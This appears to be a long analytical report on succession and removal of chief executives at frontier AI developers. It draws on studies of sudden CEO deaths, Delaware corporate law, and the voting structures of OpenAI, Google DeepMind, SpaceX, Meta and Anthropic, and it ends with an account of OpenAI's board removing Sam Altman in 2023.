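Averages this small hide large movements in both directions. When Melvin Gordon, the head of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll, died unexpectedly in January 2015, the company's value rose 7%, or about $140 million (Gilroy 2016, *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance*). Quigley and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each reaction, whether up or down. In an earlier version of their study, summarised in Lehigh University's *Sudden CEO Deaths Rock the Stock Market, Now More Than Ever*, the average size over about a week was 2.8% for deaths in 1950–1969 and 7% for those in 1990–2009. Investors now seem to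 think that who runs a company matters more than it used to.

Jenter and colleagues examined which deaths investors treated as losses. They found 152 sudden deaths of American CEOs between 1980 and 2012, and the companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −1.72% on the day. Over four days, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%. The latest version of their paper breaks down the four-day reactions by type of CEO and company, and the earlier version compares founders with other CEOs.

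| Group | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Founders under 59 | −5.92% |
| Founders over 65 | +7.04% |
| All founders | −1.03% |
| All other CEOs | −1.01% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Listed within the previous six years | −4.0% |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% |

On average, investors reacted no differently to losing a founder than to losing any other CEO. The CEO's age mattered much more. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would increase both the good that good founders do and the harm that bad ones do. Investors may therefore react badly to losing a founder who is still building the company and well to losing one the board should have replaced years earlier.

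Frontier developers are hard to place in the table. Anthropic, for example, is newly listed, which suggests a larger loss, but it is also very large, which suggests a small one. Half of the companies in the full sample, which includes deaths after an illness, had less than $92 million in assets. Results from companies that small are a weak guide to one worth a trillion dollars or more.

Studies of start-ups found more consistent harm. Jenter and colleagues cite research from Norway and the United States in which an entrepreneur's death severely reduced a young company's growth, profitability and chance of survival. Like a start-up, an AI developer is young and depends on a few founders, but start-ups seldom have thousands of employees or billions of dollars in cash.

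A founder may also leave for a competitor, as often happens in AI. In 1999, Hayes and Schaefer compared such exits with sudden deaths. Quigley and colleagues report that share prices reacted worse when another firm hired the CEO. Employers try to hire the ablest executives, whereas accidents and heart attacks happen regardless of ability.

All this research on listed companies relies on investors' opinions. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) measures profits instead. It matches hospital records to the CEOs of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012, and compares each firm's profits when its CEO was in hospital with its profits at other times. Because the firm kept the same CEO throughout, differences between good and bad leaders could not distort the comparison.

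A CEO's ten-day hospital stay cut a firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers were hospitalized, the effect was about half as large. The damage was greater in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and both descriptions fit AI developers well.

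Stress at a failing company might have made some of these executives ill, which would reverse cause and effect. Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, and the result held. The ten days also understate the real absence. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never in hospital. But these firms usually knew that their CEO was coming back, so the study measures the cost of a temporary absence rather than a permanent loss.

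### How much of the effect is luck?

Researchers have also compared the profits of many companies over many years to estimate how much of the variation coincides with changes of CEO. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of this "CEO effect" was chance. Quigley and Donald Hambrick reported in 2015 that the effect had grown substantially since 1950.

A simple example shows why he might be right. If companies' profits each year depended only on the roll of a die, and each CEO served five years, some CEOs would have higher average profits than others by luck. A researcher who compared those averages would attribute about a fifth of the variation in profits to the CEOs, although they had no influence. Shorter terms would make this share larger, because luck would have fewer years to even out.

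Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that they had used a different statistical method and still found a CEO effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that chance still accounted for most of the effect. The dispute is a good reason to distrust any precise claim about how much of a company's performance its CEO explains.

This problem affects the research on deaths and illness much less, because that research doesn't divide up past profits in this way. Share prices always move somewhat at random, so Jenter and colleagues compared the days around each death with an ordinary four-day period shortly before it, using the same companies. In the ordinary period, the worst-performing tenth lost at least 6.1% and the best tenth gained at least 6.4%. Around the death, both figures roughly doubled, which luck would not explain.

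Investors' reactions helped predict which companies would fail, although investors could still be wrong about how much CEOs matter. Over three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies that had not lost a CEO, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. The evidence that some CEOs matter a great deal is therefore fairly strong, but it cannot identify which ones in advance, because age, company size and the other characteristics together explained only a small part of the differences.

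### What share prices cannot measure about AI developers

These studies needed hundreds of cases to find a pattern, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors revalue it only when it raises money or arranges a share sale, and these events may be months apart. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose share price also reflects advertising, cloud computing and its other businesses.

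Anthropic now has a daily share price, but too little price history for a standard event study. Jenter and colleagues' version of the market model needs prices from 230 trading days before the event. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so it will not have that much history until about October 2027. If Amodei left before then, a researcher could subtract the market's return from Anthropic's, as Jenter and colleagues do in their main results. That method assumes the share normally moves one for one with the market, which is doubtful for a new AI stock that fell 9% on its second day of trading.

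Even a perfect estimate would measure only what shareholders gained or lost. The share price might rise if a new CEO shortened safety testing to release a model sooner, even though the public would face more danger. It might fall if the new CEO delayed a profitable model that could help criminals break into computer systems. Harm to other people affects the price only if investors expect it to cost the company money, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, so the share price does not reflect any harm beyond what would bankrupt the company.

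## Who can remove a founding CEO?

Shareholders bear much of the cost when a company loses its chief executive, but they seldom decide whether to remove one. The board can dismiss a CEO, but shareholders elect the board, so a founding CEO who holds most of the votes can replace the directors.

### The chain of power in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Most of the relevant rules are in sections 141 and 142 of the state's *General Corporation Law*.

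Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, gives some of that power to someone else. Under section 142, the bylaws or the board set how long officers such as the CEO serve. If a CEO dies, resigns or loses the job, the board fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide another method. Neither section requires directors to give a reason for dismissing a CEO.

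Unless the company has adopted stricter rules, a board can fire the CEO at a meeting attended by a majority of the directors, if a majority of those present vote for it. On a board of seven, four directors could meet and three of them could fire the CEO. The board can also act by written consent without meeting, but section 141(f) then requires every director to agree. A CEO who sits on the board can refuse to sign, in which case the other directors have to hold a meeting, which can be by telephone.

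A fired CEO may still be a director. In a Delaware company with shareholders, directors cannot dismiss one another, according to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq. The state's Court of Chancery reaffirmed this rule in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, when it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board. A fired founder can therefore keep attending board meetings until their term ends or shareholders vote them out.

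Under Section 141(k) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, holders of a majority of the votes can remove one director or the whole board, with or without cause. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause such as misconduct, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a class of shares elects certain directors, only holders of that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. Several AI developers have created such classes to determine who controls the board.

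Suppose a founder is CEO, holds 60% of the shareholder votes and sits on a board of seven. The other six directors can validly dismiss the founder as CEO, but the founder can then use the 60% to remove all six, elect replacements and get the job back. The six directors know this, so they may never vote to dismiss the founder.

The table compares four developers. Anthropic, whose co-founders share control with an independent trust, follows a fifth arrangement.

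| Developer | Who can dismiss its leader | Who can replace those who decide | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The operating company's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Altman says he has no direct stake |
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's CEO | Alphabet's board | None in the lab itself |
| SpaceX, including its AI division | Holders of Class B shares, mainly Musk | Nobody, while Musk keeps most of the Class B shares | About 82% |
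| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, as controlling holder | A majority |

### OpenAI: a nonprofit above the board

OpenAI originally planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits their intervention with changing the plan. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

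The Foundation's control over the operating company's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms. While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares and, with some exceptions, to create other shares that can vote on directors. Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% after the restructuring, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, but it cannot appoint any directors.

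Both attorneys general describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore have some say in removals, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

There are thus two ways to dismiss Altman. The operating company's directors can vote him out, or the Foundation can appoint new directors who will. Unlike a controlling founder, he has no large block of votes with which to respond. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that in court in May 2026 he confirmed only an indirect interest in OpenAI, through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

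The same people can sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's, which can weaken the Foundation's check on the company. The attorneys general required only that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board. One such director is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. If most of the other directors serve on both boards, the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company, because those directors would be overruling their own decisions.

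Some of the Californian conditions address this problem, but only weakly. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, thinks the Foundation's control is "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overstates the case, because the nonprofit's directors did fire Altman in 2023. But Altman was back within five days, which supports Weissman's broader doubt about whether the Foundation can enforce its decisions.

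Under a separate condition, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors who believed that a CEO was hiding a danger could therefore dismiss the CEO without weighing the cost to investors. Lawyers for the CEO would probably reply that a dispute about honesty or management style is not a safety question, and the condition does not settle which disputes count.

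The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not give themselves a say in who runs OpenAI. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors, but this list does not include a change of CEO. Delaware asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a change of CEO. If it doesn't, both states could learn of a new CEO when the public does.

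### Google DeepMind: a post at Alphabet's discretion

The head of Google DeepMind has much less protection than any of the CEOs in the table. The lab is a unit of Alphabet and has no shareholder-elected board of its own, so Pichai can replace its leader as he would any other senior manager. When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026, Alphabet's public shareholders had no vote on the change.

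Pichai is a hired CEO who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes between them, so they control the lab, but they are two levels above the person who runs it.

Alphabet can easily arrange a succession at Google DeepMind because it can choose the date and the successor without a shareholder vote. The head of the lab would also have no independent directors to appeal to if they wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and Pichai disagreed. Michael Nicolls, who runs the AI division at SpaceX, is in a similar position under Musk.

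### SpaceX and Meta: founders who hold the votes

Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than the ordinary majority control in the Delaware example. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, described its voting rules in a preliminary prospectus filed on 3 June, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It completed the share sale on 15 June and raised about $85.7 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

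The Class A shares that the public bought carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns nearly 94% of the Class B shares. He owns slightly less than half of the company's shares but has about 82% of the votes, or 84% if he uses his options to buy more.

Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would elect five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other seats, which Musk also controls because he holds a majority of the total votes. A further provision in the prospectus names Musk and requires the approval of a majority of the Class B votes to remove him as CEO, chair or director.

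In the Delaware example, the directors could at least dismiss the founder. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk unless he votes for his own removal, even if every other director wants him to go.

Musk could also keep this protection after selling most of his stake. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so his sales would shrink the class. By the prospectus's figures, other people hold about 384 million Class B shares. Musk could keep a majority of the class with slightly more than that, or about 3% of all SpaceX shares. He would no longer have a majority of the overall vote, but he could still choose most of the directors and veto his own dismissal.

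In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn that Musk could sell any fraction of his shares without weakening his control, which is only a small exaggeration. They argue that even if investors are right that nobody could run SpaceX better, a leader who is good at increasing a company's value may not share it fairly, and the best person for the job at 54 may not be the best at 74 or 84. Musk also has no obligation to spend any particular amount of time on SpaceX, although the company has promised not to remove him.

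The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run. SpaceX defends its rules in the prospectus by saying that they discourage coercive takeovers and push would-be acquirers to negotiate with the board. That may be a good reason to make the company hard to take over, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX's directors should be unable to dismiss its chief executive.

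Zuckerberg has ordinary majority control of Meta because his shares carry extra votes, which give him more than half of the total. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, and he could then vote to replace them. While he is well and wants to stay, the outcome is much the same as at SpaceX. If he suddenly could not work, however, Meta's board, unlike SpaceX's, could appoint a new CEO without first asking the holders of a special class of shares.

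### What happens to the votes when a founder dies

When a controlling founder dies, the board usually appoints the next CEO, but the founder's votes are attached to shares, which pass to heirs or to the trustees who manage the estate. The company may have a new CEO within a day, and also a new controlling shareholder whom nobody there chose.

A company can limit this by making special shares lose their extra votes when they pass to someone else. SpaceX's Class B shares lose theirs in an ordinary sale. But according to the prospectus, each share keeps its ten votes in transfers to family members and certain trusts, and in some transfers for estate or succession planning. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect that control would pass to Musk's heirs or the managers of his trusts, and they point out that SpaceX has not told investors who those people are.

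The prospectus shows that the Elon Musk Revocable Trust holds most of the votes through about 3.8 billion Class B shares, roughly two thirds of the class. Musk is its trustee. If the trust still held the shares when he died, a single successor trustee could choose most of SpaceX's directors and, through them, the next head of a frontier developer. The trust's terms might instead name several trustees or divide the shares among several heirs, which would make control less concentrated but less predictable.

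Incapacity could be harder to deal with than death, because a CEO who is too ill to work keeps the job until they resign or someone removes them. At SpaceX, removing Musk would take Class B votes, and if he could not cast his, someone else would first need the legal authority to cast them. Until then, the board might be unable to replace a chief executive who could not work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid the problem of inheritance. If Altman died, the Foundation would still hold the Class N shares, and the operating company's board would look for a new CEO. At Google DeepMind, Pichai would appoint a successor. Meta has the same problem as SpaceX, because Zuckerberg's shares would go to whomever he had chosen.

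In 2017, OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk, their largest donor, wanted to control it. In testimony quoted by Bloomberg, Altman told a jury on 12 May 2026 that the other co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman said Musk replied that he had not thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children", which Altman called a "particularly hair-raising moment". He also testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days, but would not sign a contract saying so.

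This is one party's account of a conversation nine years earlier. Altman was a defendant in a case Musk had brought, and he introduced Musk's remark with the words "something like". Musk's lawyer opened the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Some news reports made the remark sound firmer than it was. Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children, whereas Quartz described an idea Musk floated after admitting he hadn't considered the matter.

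The co-founders were right to ask Musk about succession in 2017, whatever he said in reply. Three weeks after Altman testified, SpaceX filed a prospectus under which Musk's family could inherit his shares, which carry ten votes each, and with them control of his AI business.

### Can a court remove a founder?

Altman gave his evidence in a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024, in another attempt to remove him. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charitable mission to which Musk had given about $38 million. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and send more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the amount he sought from OpenAI and Microsoft at up to $180 billion.

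If Musk had won, a judge could have overridden OpenAI's board on who should run the company. But Musk, who made the request, controls xAI, a competitor. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding it into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned him down.

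The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

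The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. Fortune (2026) notes that they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises. The court also did not rule on whether to remove the two executives. The outcome therefore gives little guidance on how a judge would treat a similar request filed in time.

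Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. A party normally cannot appeal until the court has decided the whole case, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so he could appeal immediately. By the time of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit that summer in a separate lawsuit over OpenAI's alleged theft of trade secrets about data centres.

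The rest of the case continued. In June the judge expressed doubt about the antitrust claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. A settlement could in theory include changes to OpenAI's leadership. But the antitrust claims concern OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and investors, so they are a less direct way to remove Altman than the claims Musk lost.

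SpaceX's shareholders would find it much harder to reach a court. Under the bylaws described in its prospectus, investors need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135. Most internal disputes must go to a specialist business court in Texas. If another court issues a final judgment refusing to transfer a dispute there, the dispute goes to private arbitration. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury and, unless SpaceX agrees, to a class action.

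At OpenAI, the attorneys general are better placed than Musk was to bring a case about the mission. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco if OpenAI breaches their agreement. Unlike Musk, neither runs a competing AI company. In 2025 both chose to negotiate conditions with OpenAI rather than sue, and none of those conditions required a change of CEO.

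## Who controls Anthropic when its founders leave?

At SpaceX, Musk alone holds the votes needed to elect most directors and keep his job. Anthropic divides those powers between its seven co-founders, acting through Founder LLC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Dario Amodei left, the founders and the trust would each decide part of what happened next, and the balance of power between them would shift as more founders left.

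### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. The table combines two accounts of the prospectus, one from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and one from NDTV Profit.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
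| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the total vote stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. They also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the vote.

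*The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds that the first left control with the trust and included no special share for the founders. Founder LLC excludes Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it began and whom the company still calls a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a footnote in the prospectus confirming that he has no say over the Class F vote.

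### How the trust could remove a chief executive

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The lawyers who drafted the trust trace it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

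The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive themselves and have to work through the directors they elect. A company spokesperson said in December 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit finds no power to do so in the prospectus.

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei while directors they had elected held four of the seven board seats, those four could vote him out. If the four refused, the trustees could replace them with directors who might decide differently. The trustees could not order any director to fire him, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

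Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, the founders could not use their ordinary votes to replace the directors who had dismissed the CEO, because those votes fill only the other three seats.

All this assumes that the trust has filled its four seats. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that the trust's directors first became a majority on 14 April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. If those six had split evenly over dismissing Amodei, he would have kept his job, because a tied motion fails.

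Even with all four seats filled, the trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. thezvi describes one of the four as "trickier" than the rest, and if the founders had a say in who held it, the trust could count on only three of the seven seats. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic is giving the founders a voice in nominations by putting co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which need not be independent because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules.

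Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also let the CEO break a tied board vote, provided the CEO was a director and had no conflict of interest. The conflict rule would presumably have stopped Amodei from using this vote to save his own job, but with the board split three to three, he could have settled most other disputes. In October, loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, and it is unclear whether the tie-break survived. If it did, a new CEO would need a board seat to use it.

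### If Amodei resigned

The board would choose the next CEO. If Amodei gave up the job but kept his board seat while the trust's fourth seat was empty, six directors would choose his successor. They could split three to three, with no CEO in office to break the tie. The trust could prevent this by filling its empty seat.

It is less clear whether Amodei would stay in Founder LLC. The prospectus gives the Class F vote to "Continuing Founders", who have one vote each, but belonging to Founder LLC is not the same as running the company. Under a plan reported in September, the founders' control would last as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, according to The Information's report, which CNA relayed in *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say.

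Both details suggest that the test is whether a founder still owns shares, but neither rules out that the founder must also work at Anthropic. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) values each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so a founder who kept 2% of that stake would still have over $400 million in shares.

If Amodei stayed in Founder LLC after stepping down as CEO, it would still have seven members, any four of whom could decide its vote. He could help choose three of the directors overseeing his successor. If he left the LLC, six members would remain. A decision would still take four votes, but the group could split three to three.

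When the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote divides in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Suppose shareholders are deciding whether to keep a director whom the new CEO wants to replace. The six founders split three to three, and Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% to keep the director. If every share votes, the result is:

| Votes | To keep the director | To replace the director |
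|---|---|---|
| Class A: 49.9% of the total | 29.94% | 19.96% |
| Class F: 50.1% of the total | 30.06% | 20.04% |
| All votes | 60% | 40% |

The director stays, as would have happened without the founders' special share. If a fourth founder had sided with the new CEO, all of that share's 50.1% would have counted against the director, who would have lost by about 70% to 30%.

Under this rule, a deadlock among the six founders would leave the decision to ordinary investors, who normally cannot affect a vote. If three of the founders expect investors to agree with them, they have little reason to compromise.

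Amodei's shares might also count for more in a deadlock. He holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, and his shares normally carry 1.6% of the total vote. If the calculation includes every Class A share, the Class F votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, including his, which would double his influence to 3.2%. A founder who had left the group could therefore tip a close vote when its remaining members deadlock.

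### When the founders' share lapses

The Class F share ends once the number of founders in Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. There are seven founders, so five would have to leave. The Legal 500 points out that the share has no time limit, so if three founders stayed for 30 years, the share would last at least that long.

Dina reports that the seven founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. The Straits Times describes the seven as Founder LLC's initial members, which implies that others could join later. However, Lichtenberg's account of the 90-day rule counts only the original founders, so successors may be able to vote without counting towards the minimum of three that keeps the share in force. If they did count, Founder LLC could keep control after the original founders had left.

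Once the share lapsed, Class A shareholders would decide general shareholder matters, but the trust would still elect most of the directors because its Class T share has no expiry date. According to thezvi, the trust would then run Anthropic. Its trustees would have less to fear from the founders and more responsibility for finding directors who could replace them.

The board would also divide into three groups of directors of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to the Reuters report on KSL. On a board of seven, shareholders might fill two seats one year, two the next and three the year after.

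Companies have long used staggered terms to deter hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the shares needs more than one election to replace most of the board. At Anthropic, the trust's seats would already prevent such a buyer from taking control, so staggered terms would matter most if the trust also lost its special share. Reuters reports that Anthropic would still require directors to follow its rules on public benefit in that case.

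Once the founders have left, this protection might make Anthropic's investors wait up to three years to vote out a director who chose a poor CEO. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes their boards more responsive to shareholders.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The trust is less secure while the founders remain. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule it. NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. These may be different powers, since the trust could be overruled on one decision without being dissolved.

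If the majority vote that NPR describes includes the Class F share, it adds little protection, because seven founders who agree already control 50.1% of the vote. The requirement would matter only if the count excluded that share or required a separate majority of other holders. Employees could provide such a check through their Class E shares, which CNA describes as a planned tie-breaker on some issues.

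According to thezvi, Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees pledge to charity. Someone who pledges 100,000 shares would therefore have about 100 times the votes of a colleague who pledges 1,000. Early employees, who have had the longest to build up shares, could easily outvote hundreds of recent recruits. They may care most about the mission, but they have worked with the founders longest and may be reluctant to oppose them.

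Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trust's side wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra safety tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The trust can therefore restrain one reckless founder much better than seven founders backed by employees.

If dissolving the trust really takes the consent of all seven founders, Amodei's departure could make it harder or easier. If the rule still counted him, he could block the dissolution by refusing his consent. If it counted only the remaining founders, six people would have to agree instead of seven, and only two after four more departures.

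Class E expires with Class F, so founders and employees would both lose their special votes once the founders' share had gone. It is unclear whether ordinary shareholders could then change or abolish the trust. loops found that the pre-listing charter gave them no way to do so without the trust's consent. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. AI Lab Watch had complained earlier, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on undisclosed terms.

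If investors can abolish the trust, they could remove the main protection for Anthropic's mission when the founders are no longer there to defend it. If they can't, the trustees would control most of the board and choose their own replacements, and no outside body could dismiss them.

### How well would the arrangement work?

Anthropic's arrangement handles the loss of one founder much better than SpaceX's does. If Amodei died, no single heir could inherit control of the company, because his place in Founder LLC carries at most one vote in seven. The trust would still elect most of the directors. The confidential list of successors is a weakness, though, because investors cannot judge people whose names they don't know.

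Critics object mainly to how long founder control could last. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complains that Anthropic's structure "gives no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". His claim that it leaves full power with the seven founders overlooks the trust, but he is right that investors who thought the founders had chosen badly could do little except sell their shares.

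Investors have often accepted this bargain. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, because founders of promising companies are better placed to demand control. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays for decades.

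The trust has yet to show that it can prevail in a serious dispute with the founders. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt should fade as trustees choose their own successors, provided they don't only choose people the founders like.

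Even an independent trust might not put safety first. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty in late October. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, but he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

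These trustees are well suited to judging whether a board is doing its job, which is much of what they would need to do if Amodei left. They might find it harder to judge between two candidates who disagreed about whether a particular model was safe, and their directors might too. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both would probably have to rely on Anthropic's researchers for technical questions, including founders who still worked there.

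## Why did OpenAI's board fail to keep Sam Altman out in 2023?

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but he was back five days later. The directors had the legal authority to remove him. A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., then governed the whole organisation, and it had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. The directors could also remove one another. Anthropic's trustees have never had to test whether they could bring about a chief executive's removal.

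The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired it, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Much of the detail about the decision to remove Altman comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the participants had to explain their actions under oath.

### The year before the vote

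Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He had also discussed it "for a long time" with Murati, then chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He held back because he expected to lose, and said in a sworn October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

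His chance came in 2023, when several directors left in quick succession. Four votes were now enough to remove Altman, but two new directors loyal to him would have produced a tie, so both sides cared who filled the empty seats. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports from the court files that the board considered AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. The people he favoured included Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board.

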